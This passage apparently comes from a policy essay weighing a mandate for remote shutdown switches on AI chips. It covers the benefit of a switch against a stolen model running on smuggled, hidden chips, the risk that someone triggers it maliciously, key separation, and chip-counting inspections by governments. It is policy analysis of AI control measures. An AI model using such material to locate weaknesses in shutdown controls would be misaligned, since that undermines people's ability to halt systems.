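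The case for a chip mandate rests on emergencies that the other two can't handle, such as a stolen model running on smuggled chips in a building nobody has identified. Without a switch, there is almost no protection in those cases, so one that worked would add a great deal. Supporters also have a good argument for starting early. Barnett and colleagues warn that without significant effort now, halting AI will be difficult later even if governments want to. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

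But the baseline risk of malicious triggering is also close to zero, so all of that risk would count against the mandate. Even if the switch added the full 30 points, the break-even ratio for a $200 billion outage would be only 0.75. Staggered licences and separate keys for different batches could make such a large outage much less likely, but engineers have not yet publicly shown that a complete design works.

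Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technical controls that aren't ready, and that inspectors could start counting chips immediately. Counting chips in declared data centres won't reveal hidden ones, which are the hardest cases, but governments could use inspections while engineers build prototypes of the technical controls and outside experts try to break them. A chip mandate would be much easier to defend if those experts failed and if one stolen key could stop only a small share of the chips.
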